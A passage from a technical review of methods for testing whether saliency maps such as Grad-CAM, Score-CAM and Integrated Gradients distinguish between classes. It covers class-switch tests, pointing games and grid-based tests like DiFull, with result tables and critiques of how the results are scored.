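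Sixt and colleagues compared the maps for two classes using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how closely brightness, contrast and pattern match within small windows. They tested 200 ImageNet photographs on VGG-16, choosing the second class at random. One group of methods scored very close to 1, and the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Maps that clearly respond to the class can therefore have an SSIM well above zero, so a threshold chosen for one measure can't be used for another.

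Some published scores also need converting before anyone can compare them. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, compared the maps for the top two classes on ImageNet and defined class sensitivity as $1-\rho/2$. That formula can't give a value below 0.5, but most of their values are lower, and some are zero. The values fit $(1-\rho)/2$ instead. If they used that formula, Grad-CAM's score of 0.262 on a mid-sized vision transformer corresponds to a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.48.

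### The test of Williamson and colleagues

Williamson and colleagues ran the most detailed version of the test on CAM-style methods. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset and kept those the network classified correctly. For each image, they computed the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the maps for the two highest-scoring classes. Two random selections of 5% would share about 5% of their pixels, so the 50% threshold is lenient.

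They then applied a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the images by how far their overlap is from 50% and checks whether the images below 50% outweigh those above by more than would be expected by chance. A p-value under 0.05 counts as evidence that the median overlap is below 50%.

The table gives the p-values on ImageNet for Grad-CAM, four related methods, and CASE, a method by Williamson and colleagues that removes evidence shared with commonly confused classes. DenseNet appears twice because they tested two of its layers.

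| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

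CASE passed everywhere and Score-CAM failed only on VGG-19. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM passed only at DenseNet's last convolution.

Williamson and colleagues describe the failing maps as "nearly identical", but the test can't show that. A non-significant p-value means only that the data don't establish a median overlap below 50%. With hundreds of images, the p-values of 1 do imply that the overlap was mostly above 50%, and a test in the opposite direction would have been significant. But an overlap of 51% in every image would also give a p-value of 1, even though nearly half of each map's peak would be different, while an overlap of 49% in every image would give a p-value below 0.0001. Grad-CAM's 0.87 on ConvNeXt is inconclusive in either direction. The paper's histograms are a better guide than the table because they show the size of the overlap.

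### DenseNet and the choice of layer

All six methods passed at DenseNet's last convolution, but four failed when Williamson and colleagues moved to the final normalisation layer, just before the network pools its features for the classification head. They conclude that the last convolution contains sparse, highly class-specific features, and that the layer nearest the head is not always the best one to explain.

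DenseNet's structure suggests a less favourable explanation. Each layer in a DenseNet adds a few feature maps, or channels, to those from earlier layers in its block. The last block of DenseNet-201 starts with 896 channels and has 32 layers that add 32 channels each, so the head receives 896 + 32 × 32 = 1,920 channels. The last convolution supplies only the final 32, or 1.7%, so a map drawn there leaves out the other 1,888. A map drawn at the final normalisation layer covers all 1,920, so that layer's result is the one to use for judging whether these methods separate the classes on DenseNet.

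The evidence for sparsity also weakens when we account for the number of channels in each layer. Williamson and colleagues counted a channel as active if its average over the image exceeded 0.001. They found fewer than 20 active channels per class out of 32 at the last convolution (up to about 60%), and typically about 1,050 out of 1,920 at the normalisation layer (about 55%). The last convolution has few active channels mainly because it has few channels in total.

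They retrained DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with five random seeds, and all the methods still passed, but retraining doesn't address the choice of layer. A better control would be to draw maps from 32 randomly chosen channels of the normalisation layer. If those maps also differed between classes, the low overlap would come from using so few channels, and there would be no need to assume that the last convolution is special.

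The layer matters in other networks too. Rebuffi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave meaningful maps only at the last convolutional layer of VGG16. Features nearer the input respond to dogs and cats alike, and Grad-CAM's averaging removes the differences between locations that the gradient might still contain. In vision transformers, even a layer's name may be ambiguous. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that papers often describe Grad-CAM's input only as a "feature map" or "attention map", without identifying the exact internal representation, which readers need in order to reproduce a class-switch result.

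### Low similarity without specific evidence

Trędowicz and colleagues included a random map as a control. It got the worst possible correlation, 1.00, only because they used the same map for every class. A new random map for each class would have scored about 0, better than every real method in the runner-up test.

Real methods can improve their scores in the same way. Rebuffi and colleagues proposed adjusting the network by one small training step towards the chosen class before drawing the map, which brought the correlation closer to 0 for nearly all methods. They reasoned that the step should "destroy" the information in the map for the lowest-scoring class, and in their example that map did look more random, so the score improved because one of the two maps got worse.

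Jo and colleagues found that a method can score high on class sensitivity and low on faithfulness. On their smallest transformer, CDAM had the highest class sensitivity of the nine methods they tested, but it did worst when they removed or restored the highlighted patches and tracked the network's confidence. Even attention rollout, whose maps can't depend on the class, did better on both the removal and restoration tests.

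CASE's perfect record also needs caution. It removes what a class shares with the classes usually confused with it, which tends to push the maps of the top two classes apart whether or not what remains has much effect on the network's output. On VGG-19, LayerCAM and Score-CAM failed the class-switch test, yet blanking out the regions they highlighted lowered the network's confidence more than blanking out the regions CASE highlighted.

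### High similarity without a faulty method

Two similar classes may share evidence, as "snow leopard" and "tiger" shared the animal's face, and faithful maps of their logits will then look alike. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, notes that a third class in the image may also influence both of the classes being compared. Water, for example, could count towards both "harbour" and "beach", which would make their maps similar.

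The ResNet-50 column in the table may be a case of this. A ResNet-50 has the kind of pooled linear head for which Grad-CAM matches the CAM map. If Williamson and colleagues took their maps from its last feature grid, Grad-CAM fails there because the largest contributions to the top two logits come from much the same places, not because the method is wrong. The remedy would then be to explain the difference between the two logits rather than to find a better way of explaining each one.

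### Class pairs and controls

A single pair of classes can't separate these possibilities, but three comparisons for each image help a great deal. The first two compare the original map with the maps for the runner-up and for an unrelated class, such as a vehicle when the photograph shows a dog. The third keeps the class and changes something that shouldn't matter. Mirroring the photograph works well if it barely changes the network's scores. The map for the mirrored photograph is then flipped back and compared with the original map. If the maps are random noise, they will not match, even if the program always draws the same noise for the same class.

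| Same class, mirrored photograph | Runner-up | Unrelated class | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Similar | The map hardly depends on the class |
| Similar | Similar | Different | The top two classes share evidence |
| Similar | Different | Different | The map depends on the class |
| Different | Different | Different | The map is too unstable to interpret |

If the network has a pooled linear head, the exact CAM maps of the same two classes provide another check, because their similarity shows how much of the overlap comes from the logits themselves. If a method's maps are far more alike than the CAM maps, the method is losing information about the class, at least at that layer.

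Attention rollout or a plain edge detector gives the upper reference level, since neither depends on the class. Chance overlap is too low as the lower reference level for CAM-style methods, because objects tend to be near the centre of photographs and smooth maps of unrelated images overlap there. Comparing a method's maps across different photographs measures this overlap directly.

Removing one part of a method at a time shows where its class sensitivity comes from. Jo and colleagues' method uses a Grad-CAM map to steer attention rollout. On the mid-sized transformer, it scored 0.259, almost the same as Grad-CAM's 0.262. Without the Grad-CAM map, the score fell to zero.

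The median similarity with a confidence interval, reported separately for each kind of class pair, is more useful than a p-value from a test against 50%. Anyone claiming that two maps are practically the same should choose a threshold beforehand, such as 90% overlap, and show that the whole interval lies above it. Misclassified images should have their own row. Williamson and colleagues left them out, but they are the images for which an engineer most often wants to know why one class beat another.

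## Checking the map on photographs with several labelled objects

The class-switch test shows that a map changes with the class, but not that it highlights the right object. A method that produced new random noise for each class name would pass. Photographs in which people have marked every object allow a stricter check, in which the peak of the "dog" map should fall on the dog and the peak of the "cat" map on the cat.

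### The pointing game and its energy version

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, called this check the pointing game. For each category present in a photograph, they drew the map for that category and found its highest point. They counted a hit if the point lay on any labelled object of the category, and a miss otherwise. A category's accuracy is the fraction of its maps that scored a hit, and the final score is the average accuracy over categories. The true labels determine which maps to draw, so the score doesn't depend on whether the classifier would have named the objects correctly.

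The game looks at a single point and ignores the rest of the map. *Score-CAM* introduced an energy-based version that uses all of it. If $L^c(p)$ is the value of a non-negative map for class $c$ at location $p$, and $B$ is the target's box, the score is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{p \in B} L^c(p)}{\sum_{p} L^c(p)}.$$

(The formula printed in the paper has the same sum in the numerator and denominator, so it would always equal 1, but the paper's description in words matches the formula given here.) A map with its peak on the dog and 70% of its total on the sofa scores a hit in the first game and at most 30% in the second.

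Neither version requires the map to cover the whole object, which matters for contrastive maps. Zhang and colleagues' excitation backpropagation has a contrastive form that subtracts the evidence for "not an elephant" from the evidence for "elephant". On GoogLeNet, the contrastive form raised the pointing score on difficult VOC photographs from 60.4% to 72.3%. But when they drew a box around the highlighted area and compared it with the true box on ImageNet, the contrastive form raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%. They explain that contrastive maps usually highlight only an object's most distinctive part. Scoring maps on how fully they cover the object would therefore penalise them for being specific.

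### Why the photographs need several classes

The test needs a photograph containing at least two labelled classes, and a map for each, because a photograph of a single dog can't reveal that a method ignores the class, as the bare-wall example showed. *Score-CAM* reports that more than 60% of its maps' energy fell inside the target's box, but it used only photographs with one box for the target class and an object covering at most half the image. Those photographs need not contain a second class, so the result measures localisation and provides little evidence of class sensitivity.

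Zhang and colleagues also reported scores on a difficult subset of their photographs, in which the target's boxes cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, repeated the game with a new implementation. The table gives some of their scores for VGG16 on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 labelled categories. The last two columns rescale the first two so that always choosing the image centre scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100%.

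| Method | All photographs | Difficult subset | Gain over centre, all | Gain over centre, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.6% | 42.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Deconvolution | 67.5% | 44.2% | −7% | 3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9% | 53.0% | 21% | 18% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 77.1% | 56.6% | 25% | 25% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.9% | 66.5% | 34% | 42% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 74.0% | 56% | 55% |

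Guided backpropagation scores 75.9%, not far above the 69.6% for the image centre, which uses neither the classifier nor the class. Raw scores also fall steeply on the difficult subset, but most of the drop disappears when they are compared with this baseline. By this measure, deconvolution and contrastive excitation backpropagation both do better on the difficult subset, although deconvolution still barely beats the image centre there. The contrastive method's improvement fits its purpose of separating classes. But the subset both makes objects smaller and adds a rival class, so we can't tell from the scores which change was responsible.

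### Working out the chance level

The chance that a uniformly random point lands in a box equals the share of the image the box covers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026). The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and random points scored 61%. A method that scored 65% on those boxes would have done little better than chance.

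The outlines of the same objects covered 18% of the image on average, less than a third of the area of the boxes. Much of a typical box was therefore background, and a peak there still counted as a hit. For the energy version, the chance level is the average share of the image inside the box or outline, because a flat map would get that score.

The chance level also has to account for any tolerance around the object. Zhang and colleagues enlarged every labelled region by 15 pixels on each side, to be fair to CAM, whose maps were only seven cells across in the shorter dimension. This turns a box of 30 by 30 pixels into one of 60 by 60, so a random point is four times as likely to hit it. If the dog and the cat sit close together, the enlarged boxes may overlap, and a single point can count as a hit for both.

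### Asking people which class a map shows

Selvaraju and colleagues used human raters to test class discrimination. They took photographs from VOC 2007 with exactly two labelled categories and drew a separate picture for each category, using VGG-16 and AlexNet. They asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of the two categories each picture depicted. The test covered 90 image-category pairs and four methods of drawing the pictures, with nine ratings for each picture.

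Workers named the right category for 44.44% of the guided backpropagation pictures and 53.33% of the deconvolution pictures. Multiplying either kind of picture by the Grad-CAM map raised the figure to 61.23%. The combined picture keeps the fine detail of the pixel method but fades it where the Grad-CAM map is low, so ideally only one of the two objects remains visible.

The researchers report an improvement of 16.79 percentage points over guided backpropagation. Guessing between two categories gives 50%, so workers who saw the combined pictures did only about 11 points better than that, and they still chose the wrong category almost four times in ten. The uncertainty is also larger than it would be with 810 independent ratings per method, because nine people rated each picture. If those nine mostly agreed, the study is closer to 90 independent answers, with a standard error of about five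 points. Guided backpropagation's score would then be consistent with guessing, and the combined pictures' score would be about two standard errors above 50%.

The study also tested a picture that combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, rather than the usual heat map. A worker could recognise a horse in the combined picture because guided backpropagation had drawn its outline. A plain Grad-CAM map shown without the photograph is a coloured blob, and nobody could name a category from it.

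### Rejecting classes that are absent

The ordinary pointing game tests only the maps of classes that are in the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues thought this left out half of the problem, so they drew maps for the classifier's five highest-scoring classes, whether or not these were present. They treated a class as rejected if the maximum of its map fell below a threshold, and counted rejecting an absent class as a hit. With a GoogLeNet trained on COCO, a collection with 80 object categories, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and contrastive excitation backpropagation 60.30%. They noted that the latter highlighted arbitrary regions for classes that the network predicted but that were absent.

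This variant needs its own baseline, because a program that rejects everything without drawing a map scores 60% if three of the five predicted classes are absent on average. The threshold also works only if map strength is comparable across classes. Many programs rescale each map so that its maximum is 1, and no threshold can then reject anything. Contrastive excitation backpropagation has a related problem, because its maps always keep some positive part unless the two maps it subtracts are identical. Some of Grad-CAM's ten-point lead may come from this difference in scale rather than from better-placed peaks.

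### The restricted pointing game

The image centre is a weak baseline for class sensitivity, because a method can beat it by always finding the most conspicuous object. A better comparison is the same method without the class information. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) proposed a simple way to do this, the restricted pointing game, in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*. They draw only the map for the classifier's highest-scoring class and score it against every labelled class in the photograph.

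Suppose a photograph contains a dog and a cat that don't overlap, and "dog" has the highest score. If a method separates them perfectly, its "dog" map hits the dog and its "cat" map hits the cat, so it scores 100% in the original game. The restricted game uses the "dog" map for both objects. That map hits the dog but misses the cat, so the score falls to 50%. A method that always draws the same map, with its peak on the dog, hits the dog and misses the cat in the original game, so it scores 50%. The restricted game replaces its "cat" map with an identical "dog" map, so the score stays at 50%.

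More generally, let $x$ be the fraction of such photographs in which the "dog" map's peak falls on the dog, $y$ the fraction in which that same peak falls on the cat, and $z$ the fraction in which the "cat" map's peak falls on the cat. Then

$$\text{original} - \text{restricted} = \frac{x+z}{2} - \frac{x+y}{2} = \frac{z-y}{2}.$$

The difference measures how much more often the cat's own map finds the cat than the dog's map does. With two classes per photograph, it can be at most 50 points. Khakzar and colleagues' results for VGG-16, on VOC photographs with several classes, were:

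| Method | Original | Restricted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.1 | 48.9 | 25.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 66.2 | 54.1 | 12.1 |
| Plain gradients | 52.7 | 45.1 | 7.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 48.7 | 47.5 | 1.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ at an earlier layer | 36.3 | 37.1 | −0.8 |

If every photograph had exactly two classes, Grad-CAM's map for the second class would have found that class's object about 50 percentage points more often than its map for the top class did. For guided backpropagation, the difference would be only 2.4 points, so it would keep almost all of its original score even with a map for the wrong class.

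If the scores are equal, choosing the class doesn't help the peak find the right object, but the maps may still differ. Random noise drawn separately for each class also gives $z = y$, because the "cat" map is no more likely than the "dog" map to peak on the cat. Grad-CAM++ at the earlier layer may partly be such a case, since Khakzar and colleagues found that its maps for different classes were less alike there than at the last layer. We can then use the class-switch test to check whether the map stayed the same or changed without helping the peak find the right object.

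The restricted score doesn't measure quality by itself, and a lower score isn't better, since a method whose peaks always fall on the sky scores zero in both games. Both scores are needed, and for photographs with two classes, reporting $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately is even more informative.

### Signs, ties and resolution

Scoring details, such as the treatment of negative values, can decide which method scores best. In the earlier three-region example, the difference map for "dog" minus "cat" was 3 on the dog, −2 on the cat and 0 on the background. Setting negative values to zero puts all of the map's energy on the dog, while taking absolute values puts only 60% there. For "cat" minus "dog", the absolute map is the same, so it peaks on the dog and counts as a miss, even though the signed map correctly peaks on the cat. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values of all their maps before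 scoring, which is defensible for measuring where a map has any content, but not for testing class sensitivity.

Ties are another source of trouble. Some methods divide the photograph into patches and give every pixel in a patch the same value, so the "highest point" is a whole region. A widely used software library, Quantus, counts a hit if any pixel of that region lies on the object. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measured what this is worth on 565 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. For KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's contribution by hiding many combinations of patches, the highest region typically contained about a thousand pixels. The paper rescored the maps in two ways: by drawing one pixel at random from the tied region, and by averaging every map over cells of 16 by 16 pixels. These are some of the results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16:

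| Method | Any tied pixel | One tied pixel | 16-pixel cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 96.1% | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| LIME | 89.7% | 69.3% | 78.6% |
| TIBAV | 87.8% | 78.4% | 87.8% |
| LRP-γ | 87.3% | 87.3% | 96.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 70.6% | 70.6% | 83.5% |

LIME also works by hiding patches, TIBAV combines relevance propagation with attention, and LRP-γ is a version of relevance propagation that gives more weight to positive contributions. SmoothGrad averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image. KernelSHAP beats LRP-γ by almost nine points under the usual rule but does worse than LRP-γ under both alternatives.

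Averaging helps pixel-level maps because a single extreme pixel no longer determines the result. It also makes the test easier, as the row for TIBAV shows. TIBAV's maps already consist of 16-pixel cells, so averaging leaves them unchanged, and the score is 87.8% in both columns. The score drops to 78.4% when one pixel has to represent the cell. The last column is therefore fairer for comparing methods, but it overestimates how often the peak lies on the object.

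Some maps have no natural peak. Fong and colleagues' method, for example, produces masks that mark each pixel as either kept or blurred. To get a peak for the pointing game, they added up masks of four different sizes and smoothed the sum, so their score partly measures that extra processing.

### Rankings on other networks

On the difficult VOC photographs, Grad-CAM led contrastive excitation backpropagation by 7.5 points with VGG16, but Fong and colleagues found the two nearly level with ResNet50, at 82.3% and 82.1%. Nishankar and colleagues found much larger changes among newer architectures. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which measures how much each pixel's gradient varies when noise is added to the image. "Peak" is the share of peaks inside the box, and "energy" is the share of the map inside the object's outline.

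| Network | Grad-CAM, peak | VarGrad, peak | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 98% | 58% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93% | 76% | 56% | 40% |
| Swin-B | 100% | 71% | 51% | 39% |
| PVT-v2 | 84% | 88% | 43% | 53% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 55% | 92% | 27% | 57% |
| Chance | 61% | 61% | 18% | 18% |

On Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, every Grad-CAM peak fell inside the box, but about half of the map's energy lay outside the object. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's peaks fell inside the box less often than random points did. This network uses linear attention, which lets every location draw on the whole image and needs less computation than standard attention. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that this mixing makes the last features too uniform for Grad-CAM to place its peak correctly. They did find more uniform features in EfficientViT-B2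 than in Swin-B, but they measured only 20 images and the networks also differ in size, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

The methods' rankings on the eight networks had an average rank correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order on every network. A pointing score measured on ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence for choosing a method for another architecture. The benchmark explained only the predicted class, so Grad-CAM could have scored its 100% on Swin-B with maps that are the same for every class.

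*Playing the Network Backward* comes closer to the multi-class case with photographs from VOC 2012, where it scored a map for each labelled class except "person". On ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP scored 79.3%, compared with 96.1% on ImageNet, and LRP-γ scored 59.1%, compared with 87.3%. Rival objects aren't the only reason for the drop, because the classifier had learned ImageNet's categories and the test had to use "sorrel", a type of horse, for every horse and "monitor" for every television. A poor map for a grey horse may reflect a class that doesn't fit it.

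### What a hit establishes

If the map's peak moves from the dog to the cat when the class changes, and this holds across many photographs with results well above the restricted score, the method connects class names with the right places. This rules out maps that only trace the most conspicuous object. It doesn't establish that the classifier used those places, because people drew the boxes to mark objects, without knowing anything about the network.

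Suppose someone trained a separate object detector to find dogs and cats and presented its output as an "explanation" of the classifier. On photographs with one dog and one cat, the detector could score 100% in the original game and 50% in the restricted game, the best possible difference. Yet its maps would contain no information about the classifier, and they would stay the same if someone replaced the classifier.

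Real methods can also become less faithful as they localise better. *Playing the Network Backward* tuned a new variant of relevance propagation to place its maps on the object. On ViT-B/16, it put 71% of the map there, compared with 64% for the best earlier methods. But removing the pixels it ranked highest lowered the class score less than removing those chosen by AttnLRP, an existing method for transformers. The paper notes that sharper maps can leave out evidence the network used outside the object's outline.

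In the pointing game, a map can miss the labelled object and still correctly show what the classifier used. Zhang and colleagues list a map for "sink" that peaked on the faucet as a failure, and they attribute it to how often the two appear together. But if the classifier had learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map was right and shouldn't be judged by the box around the sink. In another of their examples, a classifier's map for "father" fell mostly on the child. They inferred that the classifier associated fathers with the presence of a child, but the same map would probably count as a miss in a pointing game with a box around the man.

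## Checking the map on grids of images where the source of evidence is known

Joining photographs of different classes into one picture avoids a problem with boxes, which is that a box around the sink can't show whether a map that peaks on the faucet is wrong. If the sink's photograph fills one quarter of the picture, the faucet is in that quarter too, so a map that marks the faucet counts as correct, but one that marks the airliner in the next quarter doesn't. The test needs only each photograph's class label, with no hand-drawn boxes.

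### The grid pointing game

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, turned this idea into a test now known as the grid pointing game. They used grids of 3 by 3 images, but most later work uses 2 by 2:

1. Choose photographs that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence.
2. Join four of them, all of different classes, into one picture.
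3. Draw a map of the whole picture for one of the four classes.
4. Set negative values to zero and compute the share of the remaining total that lies in that class's cell.
5. Do the same for the other three classes, and average over many grids.

If $A_c^+(p)$ is the positive part of the map for class $c$ at location $p$, the score is

$$L_c = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } c} A_c^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A_c^+(p)}.$$

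Suppose the four photographs show a dog, a cat, an airliner and a teapot, and the positive values of the "dog" map add up to 12, 5, 2 and 1 in their cells. The score is 12/20, or 0.60, compared with 0.25 for a flat map.

A method that draws the same map for every class also averages exactly 0.25, no matter where the map peaks, because its four scores are shares of one total and so sum to 1. The grid therefore reveals such methods without a separate restricted version of the game. Random noise also averages 0.25, so telling the two faults apart requires the class-switch test, as it does in the restricted game.

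The photographs have to be easy for the network to classify. Böhle and colleagues note that a map can be expected to single out an image only if the network can classify that image when it is shown alone.

### Two dogs in one grid

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, found a flaw in this reasoning. One of their grids has dogs of two breeds in opposite corners. The network classifies each photograph correctly on its own, but a map for the first breed, made by covering small patches and measuring the change in the output, highlights both dogs. The network pools features from the whole grid into one logit per class, so the second dog can raise the logit for the first breed, and a map that correctly shows this effect scores lower in the game.

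Selecting confidently classified photographs doesn't prevent the problem, because confidence depends only on differences between logits. Suppose a photograph of a beagle gives "beagle" a logit of 14, "foxhound" 6 and the other 998 classes 0. The probability of "beagle" is 0.999, although the photograph contains a good deal of evidence for "foxhound". Suppose a grid combines this photograph with one of a foxhound that gives "foxhound" 14, and two of objects that contribute nothing to either breed. An exact CAM map for "foxhound" divides its positive total between the foxhound and the beagle in the ratio 14 to 6, so it scores 0.70. A method that scored 1 on this grid would omit evidence that the network used.

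About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so roughly 7% of grids with randomly chosen classes contain two or more dogs. The flaw probably has a small effect on an average over thousands of grids but a large effect on any test built from similar classes. For networks with a pooled linear head, the exact CAM map's score is a better target than a score of 1.

In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) use misplaced attribution to find faults in the classifier. In one of their grids, Grad-CAM's map for "peacock" partly covers the round scale on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. They conclude that the classifier responds to the round shape. That is plausible, but the same misplaced attribution would lower Grad-CAM's score in their comparison of explanation methods. You can't tell from the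 grid alone whether the method or the classifier is responsible.

### Cutting the other cells off

Rao and colleagues removed the ambiguity by changing the network so that only one cell can affect the logit under explanation. Their test, DiFull (for "fully disconnected"), works as follows:

1. Pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately, so that no feature depends on two photographs.
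2. Place the four sets of feature maps side by side, in the layout of the grid.
3. Give each cell its own copy of the classification head, which pools features from that cell only.
4. Draw a map for the target class's logit from its own cell's head, and score it as in the grid pointing game.

Changing the other three photographs does not affect this logit, so positive attribution in their cells is an error, apart from slight leakage across the borders when software enlarges a coarse map. Blanking out those photographs instead would not guarantee that their cells had no influence, since a blank patch can still affect a network through its shape and position.

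The disconnected network is rather artificial, so Rao and colleagues also proposed DiPart, which cuts fewer connections. The whole grid passes through the convolutional layers together, and only the pooling is separate for each cell. Features near a border can then depend on the photographs on both sides of it.

| Test | What can affect the target logit | Attribution outside the target cell |
|---|---|---|
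| Grid pointing game | All four cells | An error, or evidence the network used |
| DiPart | The target cell and nearby parts of other cells | Possibly correct near a border |
| DiFull | The target cell only | An error |

In DiFull and DiPart, the bottom-right photograph belongs to the same class as the top-left one. If all four classes were different, a method that highlighted everything resembling the target class would score well, because the other cells would contain little to highlight. But if both photographs show dogs of the same breed, for example, such a method marks both dogs and loses about half its score. Repeating a class would make no sense in the ordinary grid pointing game, where both dogs contribute to the logit.

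The researchers extended the study to larger networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). They reported results mainly for VGG19 and ResNet-152 and checked five other convolutional networks. They built 2 by 2 grids from ImageNet photographs that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence, and drew 2,000 maps per method for each of the three tests.

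### Grad-CAM's attributions to cells without influence

At the last layer, Grad-CAM did well in the grid pointing game but worse on DiFull, where it marked both photographs of the repeated class. This happens because Grad-CAM averages gradients. Suppose each photograph fills one cell of the feature grid, and a "fur" feature has an activation of 3 for each of the two dogs and 0 elsewhere. The top-left head gives fur a weight of 2, so the gradient is 2 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages these to 0.5 and multiplies every activation by that average, so each dog gets 1.5 and the score is 0.5. HiResCAM skips the averaging, so the top-left dog gets 6, the other gets 0, and the score is 1.

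Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM also marked both photographs, but Layer-CAM, which doesn't pool its weights over locations, did not.

This is a definite error, but it doesn't invalidate every Grad-CAM map. The averaging does no harm in an ordinary ResNet, which has a pooled linear head. It matters for classifiers whose heads give different locations different weights, such as the models Rao and colleagues mention that learn to rely on a fixed region of the image.

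Passing DiFull is also weak evidence that a map is specific to a class. Gradient methods score almost perfectly because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Even guided backpropagation passes, although its maps barely change with the class on an ordinary network. DiFull uses a different head for each target cell, so a method can score 1 by identifying which pixels are connected to that head, without distinguishing between the head's classes. Rao and colleagues call the test a coarse sanity check and note that it does not check whether the attribution within the target cell is correct.

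### Comparing methods at the same layer

Arias-Duart and colleagues ran one of the larger early comparisons on grids. Their version of the test, Focus, puts two photographs of the target class and two of other classes in each grid, so the score expected by chance is 0.5. They placed the photographs at random because scores were higher when the two target photographs were next to each other. As a check, they replaced a trained VGG16 with one with random weights, and Grad-CAM's average score fell from 0.94 to 0.49.

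For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM both scored 0.88, Grad-CAM++ 0.69, Integrated Gradients 0.61 and SmoothGrad 0.58. The researchers concluded that Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad produce "class-agnostic explanations".

This ranking compares methods that explain different amounts of the network. Grad-CAM started from the last convolutional layer, while Integrated Gradients started from the pixels and had to trace evidence through every layer, which is much harder. To make the comparison fair, Rao and colleagues split the network at the same layer for every method, treated everything before the split as preprocessing, and applied the methods to the rest. They repeated this with the split at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

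| Method | Grid game, input | Grid game, last layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, input-times-gradient | Near chance | Similar to Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect |
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation | Near chance | At or slightly above chance | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Below chance on VGG19 | Good | Marks the repeated class |
| Relevance propagation, positive contributions only | Good | Good | Nearly perfect |
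| Occlusion | Weaker than at the last layer | Good | Good |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Inconsistent |

Occlusion slides a blank patch over the image or feature maps and records the change in output. RISE covers random areas instead and combines the results of many masks.

Integrated Gradients thus does as well as Grad-CAM when both explain the same part of the network. This must be true for a pooled linear head, because multiplying the last features by their gradients gives the CAM map, and so does Integrated Gradients if its path starts from features of zero. The plain gradient at those features leaves out the activations and has the same value at every location, so its map is flat and scores only 0.25.

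Rao and colleagues describe the choice of which layer to explain as a trade-off that depends on what the user needs. Maps from the last layer leave out how the network produced the features, while maps from the input cover the whole computation but are often too noisy to use. The same-layer comparison doesn't show that the last layer is the right one to explain.

Blurring the map is an easy way to remove some of the noise. Suppose the positive pixels in each of the four cells add up to 100, while the negative ones add up to −90 in the dog's cell and −100 in each of the others. The score ignores negative values, so it is 100/400, or 0.25. If blurring lets the values within each cell cancel, only the dog's cell has anything left, and the score rises to 1. On VGG19, Rao and colleagues blurred the input-level maps of Integrated Gradients with a filter 257 pixels wide, and the maps then scored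 higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. But that filter is wider than each photograph in the grid, which is 224 pixels wide, and in a real photograph of a dog beside a cat it could easily merge the two animals.

Blurring also helped input-times-gradient on VGG19 but not on the ResNets. The researchers suspected batch normalisation, a layer that recentres features around zero and so scrambles the signs of their contributions. Blurring did not consistently help on a VGG19 with batch normalisation either, which supports their explanation.

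Relevance propagation's good scores at the input depend on the setting $\gamma$, which controls how much extra weight positive contributions receive on the way back through the network. Values up to 0.01 gave poor results, especially at the input, and large values gave good ones. Rao and colleagues think large values carry the signs found at the last layer back to the pixels, ignoring negative contributions in between. If so, the input-level score mostly reflects the last layer. They also show that relevance propagation can mark pixels with no influence if the network is rewritten in an equivalent form, so even its nearly perfect DiFull result isn't guaranteed.

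### How the scoring rule changes the result

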